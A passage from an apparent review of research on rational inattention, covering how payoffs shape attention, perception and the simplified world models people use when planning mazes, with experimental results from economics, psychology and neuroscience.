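Taubinsky and Rees-Jones come closer to this in *Attention Variation and Welfare* (2018). They ran an online shopping experiment in which 2,998 people bought ordinary household products at different tax rates. When the displayed price left out normal sales taxes, people reacted as if the taxes were only 25% as large. When the taxes tripled, attention to them nearly doubled. The loss from ignoring a tax grows roughly with the square of the tax, so the stakes rose about ninefold. As in the ball experiments, attention rose with the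 stakes, but by a much smaller factor.

Surveys also suggest that managers attend more to what matters for their decisions. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar surveyed firms in New Zealand for *How Do Firms Form Their Expectations?* (2018) and found that managers disagreed widely even about recent inflation. Most did not consider inflation important to their decisions and put little effort into following it. Firms with stronger incentives to be informed, such as those facing more competition, tended to know more. However, firms facing more competition may also differ in many other ways, including how good their managers are.

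Another approach is to tell people the inflation rate and see how much they change their expectations. People who have been following inflation closely should react less, because they already know most of what they are told. Suppose someone's uncertainty about inflation has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and they treat the new figure as accurate to within 1 point. By Bayes' rule, they should move 80% of the way to the new figure. If following the news had already reduced their uncertainty to 1 point, they should move only 50% of the way. In *Rational inattention during an RCT*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt derive how the results of this kind of experiment should vary with people's circumstances.

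Several studies find that people pay more attention to inflation when it is high, as the theory predicts. In *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices* (2017), Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia found that people in the United States, where inflation was around 2%, held weaker prior beliefs about inflation and were more easily swayed by new information than people in Argentina, where it was above 20%. Weber, Candia and colleagues found in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (2023) that households and firms in advanced economies reacted less to information about inflation after inflation rose. In *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023), Pfäuti estimates that Americans' attention to inflation doubles when the rate exceeds about 4%.

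People lose more by ignoring inflation when it is high, but high inflation is also more volatile and in the news every day. People may know more about it because they have more reason to look, which would be an effect of payoffs. Their knowledge could also increase without any effect of payoffs, because there is more to learn or because the news is difficult to avoid.

### Investors, landlords and employers

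Fund managers have strong incentives to pay attention to the right information. Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp argue in *A Rational Theory of Mutual Funds' Attention Allocation* (2016) that managers should study individual companies during expansions and the whole economy during recessions, when market-wide risk is higher and investors demand more compensation for bearing it. The paper tests this with data on American equity funds. During recessions, the funds' holdings were more closely related to later news about the economy, and during expansions, to later news about particular companies.

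An earlier study by the same researchers, *Time-Varying Fund Manager Skill* (2014), found that managers who picked stocks well in expansions also tended to time the market well in recessions. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from two groups of specialists who do well at different times. But recessions change both the size of the risks and the payoff from understanding them. The researchers also inferred what managers had learned by looking at what they bought, without observing what they read.

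In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues observed attention more directly. They sent fictitious applications to employers in the Czech Republic and Germany and to landlords in the Czech Republic, and recorded whether recipients opened links to more information about the applicant. Employers made less effort to read about applicants with names typical of an ethnic minority. Landlords made more effort to read about such applicants, but invited them to viewings less often.

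Landlords and employers benefit from different information. Suppose a landlord gains 1 from a good tenant and loses 1 from a bad one, and expects 90% of majority applicants and 70% of minority applicants to be good. The landlord would accept both groups by default, so a closer look is useful only for catching bad tenants. A perfect check is worth 0.1 per majority applicant and 0.3 per minority applicant. Suppose an employer gains 1 from interviewing a suitable candidate and loses 1 from interviewing an unsuitable one, and expects only 20% of majority applicants and 5% of minority applicants to be suitable. The employer would reject both groups by default, so a check is useful only for finding suitable candidates. It is worth 0.2 per majority applicant and 0.05 per minority applicant.

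A simple reluctance to deal with minority applicants could explain the employers' behaviour, but not the landlords' extra reading. The theory of costly attention explains both. It also implies that discrimination can start before anyone judges an application, since a good CV doesn't help an applicant if the employer never opens it. However, Dean and Neligh point out that this field experiment was not designed to test whether the choices meet all the conditions of rational inattention.

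### Attention, taste or belief?

Even direct records of attention don't show why people start with a particular default. A landlord might expect minority tenants to be less reliable, or might dislike having them. Either would bring the decision closer to the point where more information could change it, and so could lead the landlord to read more.

The problem is harder when researchers see only what people chose. Matějka and McKay's formula includes P(i), which is how often the agent chooses option i overall. An ordinary logit model omits this term, so researchers who use one will interpret the term's effect as a taste for option i worth λ log₂ P(i).

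This mistake can be large. When the bus was fast on 40% of days, the traveller who gave up ½ in payoff per bit of information took it only a fifth of the time. An analyst fitting the ordinary logit model would conclude that the traveller dislikes buses, with a fixed effect on payoff of ½ × log₂(¼) = −1, which is as large in size as the whole difference between a fast bus and a slow one. If the bus becomes fast on half of all days, the traveller takes it half the time and the apparent dislike disappears, because it reflected the traveller's belief about how often the bus is fast, not their tastes.

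Hard-to-process information and low stakes can also produce the same choices. If all the payoffs double and the deduction for each bit of information doubles too, the formula gives exactly the same choices. A customer who hardly reacts to a better product may not care much about quality, or may care a lot but find it hard to judge.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) points out that an analyst using market data can see market shares and features of each market, but not individual tastes or what people learned before choosing. The proposed model includes an observable feature of the market that changes how hard it is to get information. This could be something that makes products easier to compare without making them more attractive, but such features may be hard to find.

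Laboratory experiments avoid much of this because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Dewan and Neligh used dots instead of gambles because the correct number of dots does not depend on anyone's taste for risk. An experimenter can also see what each person would have chosen with perfect information. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2018) argue in *Attention and Selection Effects*, an earlier version of their study, that neither ordinary market data nor a field experiment would have let them both learn this and isolate the effect of acquiring information.

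## Do stakes change perception itself, or only the response?

The lopsided errors that Chris Sims found in judgments of loudness could reflect either what people heard or how they answered. Only a change in what they heard would be payoff-dependent perception. A change in how they answered would be a change in the control rule, which the separation principle allows to depend on the goal. Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard method for telling such cases apart, but it can only partly separate them.

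Suppose a hotel's night porter listens for the doorbell over street noise. Each sound gives the porter some amount of evidence that the bell rang. The evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if there is only traffic and on d′ if the bell is ringing. The porter goes to the door whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. A researcher can calculate both from the hit rate H (how often the porter goes to the door when the bell rang) and the false-alarm rate F (how often the porter goes when it didn't):

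d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If the bell is as likely to have rung as not, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is 0. If ignoring a guest is four times as bad as a wasted trip, the porter should go to the door whenever the chance of a guest is above 20%, instead of 50%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
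|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Ignoring a guest costs four times as much | 95% | 38% | 2 | −0.69 |
| Equal costs, sharper hearing | 89% | 11% | 2.5 | 0 |

The porter makes more mistakes in the second row than in the first, 21% instead of 16%, but hears equally well and has the same belief about the bell after any given sound. Only the action has changed, so the separation is intact. In the third row, the porter has a better encoder. If higher stakes moved the porter from the first row to the third, they would have changed perception.

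A change in c is harder to interpret. If the porter's wish for guests made every sound seem slightly more like a bell, adding the same amount to the evidence each time, hits and false alarms would rise exactly as in the second row. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) point out in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* that signal detection theory can't show whether such a shift comes from what people perceive or how they respond.

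d′ can rise because an observer is trying harder overall, so a rise doesn't show that payoffs redistribute precision. To test for redistribution, an experimenter has to compare d′ across different stimuli while holding overall effort steady.

### The same stripes, paid in two ways

Schaffner and colleagues tried to show in people whether a code changes when the goal does. They could not show this with their blowfly data, which came from six cells in a single setting.

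In the new experiments, people saw two striped patches for 0.6 seconds and chose the one whose stripes were closer to a 45° diagonal. Under an accuracy rule, they earned 15 Swiss francs for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. Under a reward rule, they earned the value of the patch they chose, which rose steadily from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 francs for 45° stripes. The median payoff was almost the same under both rules (15.00 and 14.70 francs), so neither rule gave people much more reason to try hard than the other.

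The two reward rules differ in the same way as giving a monkey a treat for each correct choice and letting it eat the fruit it chooses. As in natural scenes, horizontal and vertical stripes were more common than diagonals, appearing about 3.4 times as often under both rules. Under the power-law code, the typical error for diagonals should be about 3.4 times as large as for horizontal stripes if people minimise mistakes, but only 2.2 times as large if they minimise lost reward.

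In the first experiment, 25 people trained under the accuracy rule and the reward rule on different days. Under the reward rule, q, which measures how strongly precision follows frequency, fell by 0.29 between the early and late choices. Overall sensitivity, k, did not change. By the end, q was 0.38 lower under the reward rule than under the accuracy rule. People had become better at judging diagonals relative to other orientations.

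The ideal values of q for the two rules are 0.67 apart, so people moved roughly half that distance. Attention in the ball-counting experiments also responded to payoffs in the direction the theory predicts, but by less than it predicts.

Schaffner and colleagues used a second task to test whether training had changed how people saw the patches or only how they chose between them. Before and after training, people saw a single patch at the side of the screen, then rotated another patch in the middle to match it. After training under the reward rule, their settings became more consistent for diagonals and slightly less consistent for stripes close to horizontal or vertical. Training under the accuracy rule had no such effect. A habit of favouring diagonals would shift people's average setting, but it would not obviously explain these changes in consistency.

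A second experiment, with 61 people, tested where in the visual system the change happens. Each person trained under one rule, with patches only in the upper half or only in the lower half of the screen. People trained under the reward rule showed the change in consistency only where they had trained. This suggests that the change occurs early in visual processing, because early visual areas keep a map of the visual field, whereas later stages of decision-making should apply what they have learned to any location.

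However, the statistical support is modest. The reported P values are 0.03 for the fall in q and 0.04 for each of three other results: the change in consistency, its restriction to trained places and the difference between the two groups in this respect. These values are one-sided, so each estimates the probability that the true effect is absent or runs the other way. The more common two-sided values would be roughly twice as large and miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison of q between the two rules has stronger support (P = 0.004).

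The design rules out some simpler explanations. The researchers used an eye tracker to check that people kept looking at a cross in the middle of the screen, and excluded 12 who often looked away. Hurrying didn't help, because everyone had to wait the full 2.5 seconds allowed for an answer. This matters because penalizing slow answers changes which code is best in simulations by Schaffner and colleagues.

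Schaffner and colleagues also reanalysed brain scans from an earlier study in which people imagined unfamiliar survival situations and had to use the same items in very different ways. Switching between goals changed how the brain represented the items, both in the early visual areas V1 to V3 and in a later area that helps to recognise objects. They note that this supports the general idea that goals affect early vision but doesn't test their quantitative theory. The brain may also represent an object's features and its usefulness side by side, so the result doesn't mean that these areas discard accurate information.

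### Seeing and judging

Many earlier claims that wants affect perception have not survived scrutiny. In 1947, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated the size more than rich ones. The finding started the New Look movement in psychology. But in follow-up studies, the effect appeared only when people judged the coins from memory, not while looking at them.

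Researchers have since revived such claims. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of desires, emotions, beliefs and similar states on what people see. They argue that none of these papers provides compelling evidence, because the effects could have arisen in judgment, memory or attention, or from participants doing what they thought the experimenter wanted.

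One of Firestone and Scholl's tests is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are strangely elongated. Contrary to what some people once thought, an eye defect that stretched everything he saw could not explain them, because his canvas would have looked stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out in the painting. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a report that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. People in the original study rated the room's brightness with a number, but Firestone and Scholl asked people to choose a matching grey patch. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should vanish. The effect remained, so it could not have been a change in how things looked.

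The El Greco test works for distortions that affect the object and the measuring device equally, but it is less useful for changes in precision. If stripes became easier to tell apart, a person would match them more consistently, whether or not the change also applied to the matching patch. Schaffner and colleagues found changes in precision, so the test doesn't undermine their findings.

Firestone and Scholl distinguish between changing how the visual system processes its input and changing the input itself. Someone who wants to see darkness can close their eyes, but this reveals nothing new about how the mind works. Their thesis concerns only the processing. Rational inattention would be true even if payoffs changed only the input, by determining what people look at.

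### Wishful seeing

Other researchers maintain that motivation does affect the processing. Leong and collaborators pay people in a brain scanner to sort ambiguous images into two categories, with a bonus that makes one category more welcome. In a 2019 version with 30 participants, the images were blends of a face and a scene, and participants earned 10 cents for correctly judging which was stronger. Before each image, a teammate or an opponent bet 40 cents on one of the categories. Participants gained if the teammate was right or the opponent was wrong. The bet's outcome depended only on the image, so they would earn the most by ignoring the bet. Instead, they leaned towards the category they hoped for, and people with a stronger bias earned less.

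To separate perception from response, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds. They interpreted a starting point closer to one threshold as a response bias, and faster accumulation towards it as a perceptual bias. The model that fitted best had both. Patterns of activity in visual areas also shifted towards the category that people wanted to see, especially in people whose answers were more biased. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* likewise argues that motivation biases both perception and action, through different brain systems.

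Rational inattention doesn't predict this bias. The bonus didn't make mistakes about faces more costly than mistakes about scenes, so it gave people no reason to process the two differently. If people really saw more of what they hoped for, their estimator was faulty. Separation would then fail, but in a different way than when an agent chooses a better sensor.

Wolf and colleagues doubt that the effect was perceptual. A response bias that grows during the trial can make evidence appear to accumulate faster, and similar changes occur when people choose movements for reward instead of judging images. They also suspect that people look at different parts of an image depending on what they hope to see, which could affect brain activity as well as answers.

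Wolf and colleagues asked 16 people to look at blends of faces and houses, and at drawings that can be seen in two ways, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People's gaze typically shifted about a third of a second before they reported that a blend had switched from face to house or back. They also looked at different places depending on which version they were asked to try to see. In a further experiment, the researchers told 24 people where to look, which affected what those people saw in the blends and in three of the four drawings.

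The exception was a drawing that resembles both a seal and a donkey. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning had used it in a well-known experiment, in which most people reported seeing whichever animal would earn them pleasant food. Wolf and colleagues therefore did not show that gaze explains that result. In these two experiments, they also offered no reward for seeing one version rather than the other, so they showed only that gaze could produce effects like those attributed to motivation.

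In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues did vary the rewards. Sixty people looked for digits hidden in visual noise on two discs. Correctly spotting a digit earned its value in points, and one disc had mostly high digits while the other had mostly low ones. Sensitivity was 0.63 at the more valuable disc and 0.45 at the other, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. On average, people's eyes landed slightly closer to the more valuable disc. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found no sign of a remaining difference in sensitivity.

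They conclude that motivation changes where people look and what they say, but not how they perceive. This conclusion depends on where perception begins. Gaze direction is part of sensing, because it helps determine what reaches the estimator and how precisely. If people look towards valuable digits and therefore see them more clearly, their perception is payoff-dependent even if the brain processes its input the same way. However, eye movements can't easily explain the results of Schaffner and colleagues, because their participants had to keep their gaze fixed.

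### Old beliefs under new payoffs

In 2009, the vision scientists Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a more direct test of whether people keep their beliefs separate from their goals. In Bayesian accounts of perception, people combine a prior (what they expect before looking) with a likelihood (how well each possibility would explain what they see), and use the payoffs to choose an action. But with enough practice, someone could also perform well by memorising which action works in each situation, so good performance alone doesn't show that people keep the prior, likelihood and payoffs separate.

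*A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes Maloney and Mamassian's procedure, Bayesian transfer, as a way to test whether people learn probabilities separately from penalties. People first practise two tasks extensively, and the experimenter then combines parts of each into a new one. Suppose a hidden target is usually on the left in one game, where all misses carry the same penalty. In another game, the target is usually on the right, and the penalty is larger for aiming too far to the right than too far to the left. The new game has the target from the first game and the penalties from the second. Someone who has learned the target's usual position separately from the penalties can play the new game well immediately, while someone who has only memorised where to aim must start again.

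The procedure works for any of the ingredients. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, people guess the position of a hidden octopus from eight dots that represent its tentacles. The colour of the dots indicates how widely the octopus tends to roam. The dots have a small or medium spread in the first three blocks, and the experimenters introduce a wider spread in the fourth. A person with separate beliefs should immediately rely less on the tentacles and more on the octopus's usual position. *Are we really Bayesian?* reports that people are worse than ideal at transferring knowledge in probabilistic inference tasks.

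The octopus task introduces a less reliable cue, so it tests whether people separate expectations from evidence, not beliefs from payoffs. Poor transfer would also be ambiguous, because it might mean that a person's beliefs depend on the payoffs they learned them under or that the person never formed reusable beliefs.

An experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of new payoffs, though they did not design it as a transfer test. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. In the first half, neither answer brought a special reward. In the second half, correctly choosing one dot earned 10 cents and correctly choosing the other earned 1 cent. If wrong answers cost nothing, a person should give the better-paid answer unless they are at least 91% sure that it is wrong.

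People's answers shifted strongly towards the better-paid option. If the payoffs had changed how fast the dots seemed to move, people's eyes should also have followed the better-paid dot faster, because the eyes tend to track perceived rather than actual motion. The average shift in eye speed was only 0.04, on a scale where the shift in answers was 1.75. But with only 20 people, the data are still consistent with a shift in eye speed about half as large as the shift in answers. In some situations, eye movements also don't match what people perceive.

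The result supports the view that the estimator is separate from payoffs, but it isn't evidence against payoff-dependent sensing. A person comparing two speeds needs to know both, so rewarding one answer more gives little reason to perceive one dot more precisely than the other. The reward rule for striped patches was different because it made people lose more reward for mistakes on some pairs than on others.

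### Attention that outlasts the reward

Attention doesn't always shift as soon as payoffs change, though it should if payoffs determine what people attend to. The review *Visual attention* describes an experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues in which people first learned that targets of a certain colour brought a high reward. They then searched for a target defined by its shape, so colour no longer mattered, but a distractor in the previously rewarded colour still slowed them down.

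A companion study, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), used distractors that already stood out. A distractor that people had learned to associate with a large reward slowed their search more than an equally conspicuous one associated with a small reward. The difference faded over several hundred trials.

A rationally inattentive person who knew that the colour had become worthless would ignore it at once. The lag suggests that attention follows a stored estimate of value, which people revise slowly and can't switch off at will. This may be sensible if it takes a lot of effort to work out again what to attend to, but what a person notices can then reflect an earlier goal instead of the current one.

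A rival explanation is that people repeatedly pick out the rewarded colour during training, and this habit alone, without any effect of reward, might make the colour hard to ignore later. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* describes how the psychologist Mike Le Pelley and colleagues addressed this objection. In their task, the colour of a distractor indicates how much a correct response to the target will earn, but the distractor is never the target, so people never have to select the colour. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* adds that the reward depends on responding quickly as well as accurately, so attending to the distractor can only hinder them. Both papers find that reward still affects what captures attention, which makes habit an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

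A slower response doesn't by itself show that people perceive the distractor more precisely, but brain measurements give some further support for this. Itthipuripat, Vo and colleagues (2019) report in *Value-driven attentional capture enhances distractor representations in early visual cortex* that the effect reaches the first stages of visual processing in the cortex.

### A signal about reward, or a sharper picture?

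Recordings from animals show that reward affects the visual system in two easily confused ways. Some cells fire when water is due, so they carry information about reward. Groups of cells can also distinguish two patterns more reliably because one has been paired with water, so they carry more information about the patterns. Only the second effect makes vision more precise.

When a flash of light predicts water after a delay, some cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) learn to represent the length of that delay. Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021), in *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes Evoke Persistent but Not Interval Timing Activity*, tested whether this requires a reward. When a cue predicted an outcome that didn't matter to the animal, V1 activity still continued after the cue but didn't track the delay. So what these cells represent depends on whether the outcome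 matters to the animal, but this doesn't show that the animal sees a rewarded cue more clearly.

Reward signals are also common outside V1. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 54,039 units, most of them presumably single cells, across six visual areas in 54 mice. The mice earned water by licking when an image changed. About a fifth of the units responded differently around the time of a reward than when the mouse missed a change or passively watched the same images. Most of these units fired less, including 86% of those in V1, and some began to change before the water arrived. However, in both comparisons the mouse licked only when it earned a reward, so they can't on their own separate the effect of reward from that of licking. Signals of this kind also don't show whether the mouse saw the images more precisely.

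A similar effect occurs in the superior colliculus, which receives input directly from the retina, and licking does not explain it. Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder (2023), in *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice*, found that about 20% of visually responsive cells responded differently to images when the previous trial had been rewarded. Most of the affected responses became stronger, and changes in pupil size did not account for this. Stronger responses may make images easier to tell apart, but not if the noise grows along with them.

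Henschke, Dylda and colleagues measured precision more directly in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2020). Mice ran on a treadmill while looking at stripes of one orientation for 15 minutes a day over five days. Before and after this period, the researchers showed them four orientations and tested how well a computer could identify each one from the activity of V1 cells. In mice that had learned to get water while seeing the stripes, accuracy for that orientation rose by about 10%. Without a reward, repeated viewing either had no effect or made fewer cells respond selectively to the stripes.

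These cells did more than signal reward. When the researchers paired a second orientation with the same reward, the cells' responses to the two orientations became easier to tell apart. If the cells had represented only how much water to expect, those responses should have become more alike.

The extra precision did not visibly reduce precision for other stimuli, as accuracy for stripes at right angles to the rewarded ones did not differ between the groups of mice. This fits a penalty on each bit of information better than a fixed capacity. By contrast, the people trained by Schaffner and colleagues seemed to gain precision for diagonals by losing some elsewhere. But with only nine mice in each group, a small loss would have been hard to detect.

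The representation also became sharper when water arrived at random, regardless of what the mouse did. These mice gained nothing by recognising the stripes, so the theory gives no reason for them to use capacity on it. The brain might instead follow a simpler rule and improve its coding of whatever is in view when rewards arrive. In most natural settings, this rule would make coding more precise where that is useful, without the animal having to work out what each piece of information is worth. The review *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* reports that V1 cells that signal value in macaques are also strongly affected by attention, so a reward signal might itself help to direct precision.

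Both kinds of change also occur in the brain's maps of space. In 2018, Jeffrey Gauthier and David Tank reported that a small group of cells in the mouse hippocampus encodes reward, firing near it even after the experimenter moves it. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced locations. In 2019, Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that these locations move towards learned goals in rats, although grid cells were long thought to provide a map that does not depend on an animal's goals. In the same year, William Butler, Kiah Hardcastle and Lisa Giocomo found that after rats learned where to go for a reward, researchers could work out a rat's position from entorhinal activity more accurately when the rat was near that place.

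## Do people plan with a model of the world shaped by the goal?

Someone planning a route with a street map can see every street but can keep only part of the map in mind while comparing routes. Psychologists and AI researchers have mostly assumed that planners save effort by considering fewer sequences of actions, for example by thinking only a few moves ahead, while their model of the problem stays the same. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people also simplify the model, and that their goal determines which parts they leave out. If so, payoffs shape an agent's world model even when the agent can see everything.

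### A model with parts left out

Ho and colleagues describe a task by its possible states and actions, a payoff for each state, and a set of cause-effect relations that determine where each action leads. In a maze, one such relation is that moving into a certain obstacle leaves you where you were. A construal, c, is the subset of relations that the planner keeps in mind. If φᵢ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that relation i gives to reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the simplified world works like this:

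P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), multiplied over the relations in c

The planner finds the best plan for this simplified world, π_c, and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here U(π_c) is the expected payoff of following the plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of relations in the construal. Ho and colleagues use the name *value-guided construal* for the theory that people choose construals by this value. It resembles rational inattention with a penalty on information, except that the penalty applies to each relation instead of each bit. Leaving something out also has a different effect. The traveller who never checks the timetable remains unsure whether the bus is fast, whereas a planner who leaves out an obstacle acts as though it did not exist.

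Suppose a small maze has three corridors leading from the start to a goal in the east. Obstacle A blocks the shortest, which takes 3 steps, and obstacle B blocks the next, which takes 7. The longest takes 9 steps and is clear. Two other corridors lead west. Obstacle C blocks one, which takes 3 steps, and the other takes 7 steps and is clear. As in Ho and colleagues' calculations, each step lowers the payoff by 1, and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before. A planner who runs into an obstacle missing from the construal pushes against it forever, for a total payoff of −100.

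| Obstacles in the construal | Value if the goal is in the east | Value if the goal is in the west |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100 |
| A and B | −10.6 | −102 |
| C | −101 | −7.8 |
| A, B and C | −11.6 | −9.8 |

With the goal in the east, the best construal contains A and B. The planner takes the 9-step corridor for a payoff of −8.6, and including the two obstacles lowers the value to −10.6. B is far from this route, but a planner who left it out would choose the 7-step corridor and get stuck. If the goal moves to the west, the best construal contains only C, although the maze is the same.

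### Mazes and memory

To test the theory, Ho and colleagues asked people to move a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had the same walls in the centre and seven obstacles, all visible from the beginning. The start, the goal and the obstacles were different in each maze, so people had to make a new plan every time.

In the first experiment, 161 people went through twelve mazes with 84 obstacles in total. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the researchers had predicted in their preregistration, people were more aware of obstacles that belonged in the best construal. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The model also predicted awareness when the obstacles vanished after the first move, so that people had to plan the whole route in advance.

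A harder test used four new mazes with critical obstacles. Like B, these obstacles affect the plan but lie far from the best route. Seventy-eight people planned and moved as before, then had to say which of two positions an obstacle had been in. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. This made the task a problem of sensing again, because people had to choose what to look at. They were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model included, and they looked at those obstacles for longer.

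Because people may simply remember whatever was close to their path, Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten rival predictors. Some came from search algorithms that plan with the full maze, and others were distances, such as from an obstacle to the goal or to the path taken. The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical analysis and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much the fit worsened each time, measured by AIC, a score that penalises unnecessary predictors.

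| What the researchers measured | Loss without the construal model | Loss without the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, initial mazes | 499 | 1,080 |
| Uncovering obstacles, initial mazes | 292 | 163 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 |
| Recall, critical mazes | 112 | 6 |

In the initial mazes, an obstacle's distance from the path taken predicted people's awareness of it much better than whether the obstacle mattered. But obstacles that matter often lie next to the path, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. In the critical mazes, which were designed to separate them, distance added little to the prediction.

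Two control studies tested people who did not have to plan. In one, 88 people saw the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but their task was to press a key if a red dot appeared. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of markers along a planner's path, making the same moves without having to work them out. Both groups then took the same memory test. Their results could not fully account for what the planners remembered, and the construal model still improved the predictions.

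The red-dot study comes close to holding the world fixed and changing the goal, but it compares planning with not planning. The goal and the obstacles always changed together from maze to maze, so Ho and colleagues did not test whether moving only the goal would change what people remember.

### Obstacles that get in because of their neighbours

Value-guided construal allows a planner to pick out any set of obstacles, however scattered. Visual attention is less flexible and tends to spill over from one object to its neighbours. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, examined whether this spillover affects which obstacles people represent when they plan. They reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' awareness experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people each planned routes through 24 mazes in four orientations. People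 had six seconds to plan while looking at the centre of the screen, and then had to move without seeing the obstacles.

Attention spilled over in all three experiments. In the initial maze experiment, people were more aware of an obstacle if they were aware of its two nearest neighbours, and less aware of it if they were aware of the two furthest away. This held after the researchers accounted for the construal model's predictions. Gaze can't easily explain the same pattern in the new experiment, because an eye tracker confirmed that people mostly kept looking at the centre.

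People's awareness also matched the construal model more closely when most of the important obstacles were on one side of the maze, left or right. In the new experiment, people solved these one-sided mazes faster and with fewer unnecessary moves. But in three of the twelve, they were more aware of the side that mattered less.

Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues add a spotlight to the model by averaging the original probability that an obstacle is in the construal with the mean probability for its neighbours within three squares. An obstacle with a probability of 0.9 whose neighbours average 0.1 would get 0.5. The spotlight improved the fit in all three experiments, by 85, 203 and 71 points on BIC, a score similar to AIC. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with important obstacles on both sides. For one-sided mazes, the original model was better by 42 points.

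Spatial attention seems to limit which construals a planner can choose, much as having only one test for oil limited what the prospector could learn. A person can't easily include one obstacle in a construal and leave out the one beside it, even if only the first affects the route.

People solved mazes faster on trials in which their awareness departed further from the original model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good construals help people plan. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as how one-sided a maze is, affect both awareness and speed. Performance also had little room to vary, since people solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and by a route close to the shortest.

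### Simplifying without solving the whole problem

Calculating what a construal is worth requires knowing how well the resulting plan would work in the real maze, with all its obstacles. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the best construal by making a plan for every possible subset of obstacles. A maze with seven obstacles requires 128 plans, only one of which uses the complete maze. Thirty obstacles would require over a billion. A person who worked this way would spend far more effort choosing a construal than it would take to plan with the complete maze.

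Ho and colleagues use the calculation as a standard of comparison and leave open how people come close to it. The economists answer this kind of objection by saying that people learn what to attend to from repeated decisions, but that answer is weaker here because people saw each maze for the first time.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) argues that people build their model while they plan. In this account, a planner begins with only the start, the goal and the central walls in mind, and imagines following a promising route. Before each imagined step, the planner checks the next spot in the visible maze. If there is an obstacle, the planner adds it to the model and looks for a new route. Obstacles that have not been needed for a while may fade from memory.

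In the example with the goal in the east, this planner might try the 3-step corridor and find A, try the 7-step corridor and find B, and then settle on the 9-step corridor. This produces the best construal without the planner having to consider C. But the planner chooses routes partly at random, so it might instead try the 9-step corridor right after finding A. It would then reach the goal without adding B, which the best construal always includes.

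Chen and colleagues compared both models with Ho and colleagues' data. Their own model better predicted which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 for the two sets of mazes, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. For recall, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.95 and 0.93.

In simulations on 40 random mazes, the just-in-time planner also held fewer obstacles in memory on average. It achieved the best balance between route length, memory and computation under most assumptions about how much weight each should get. Value-guided construal did best only when computation got no weight and memory got little.

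To separate the models more clearly, Chen and colleagues showed 50 people a ball above a set of obstacles and asked which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that did not affect which bucket it landed in. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but hitting one of these would change the bucket. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the obstacles that could change the answer and ignore the others. The just-in-time model predicts better memory for the obstacles that the ball is certain to hit. People's memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

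If Chen and colleagues are right, payoffs affect the model less directly than Ho and colleagues suppose. In a maze, the goal still matters because it determines which routes a person imagines. But when people predict where a ball will land, its path does not depend on what they want to know. If they only had to say whether it would land on the left or the right, value-guided construal implies that they would drop any obstacle that no longer affected the answer, but a just-in-time planner would still add every obstacle that the imagined ball hit. Chen and colleagues did not compare different questions about the same scene, so this difference remains untested. Their clearest result also comes from a prediction task, whereas Ho and colleagues developed their theory for choosing actions.

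The spotlight and the just-in-time process could work together. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that attention first narrows the scene based on its rough layout, and people then select obstacles as they imagine a route.

### What people remember and what they planned with

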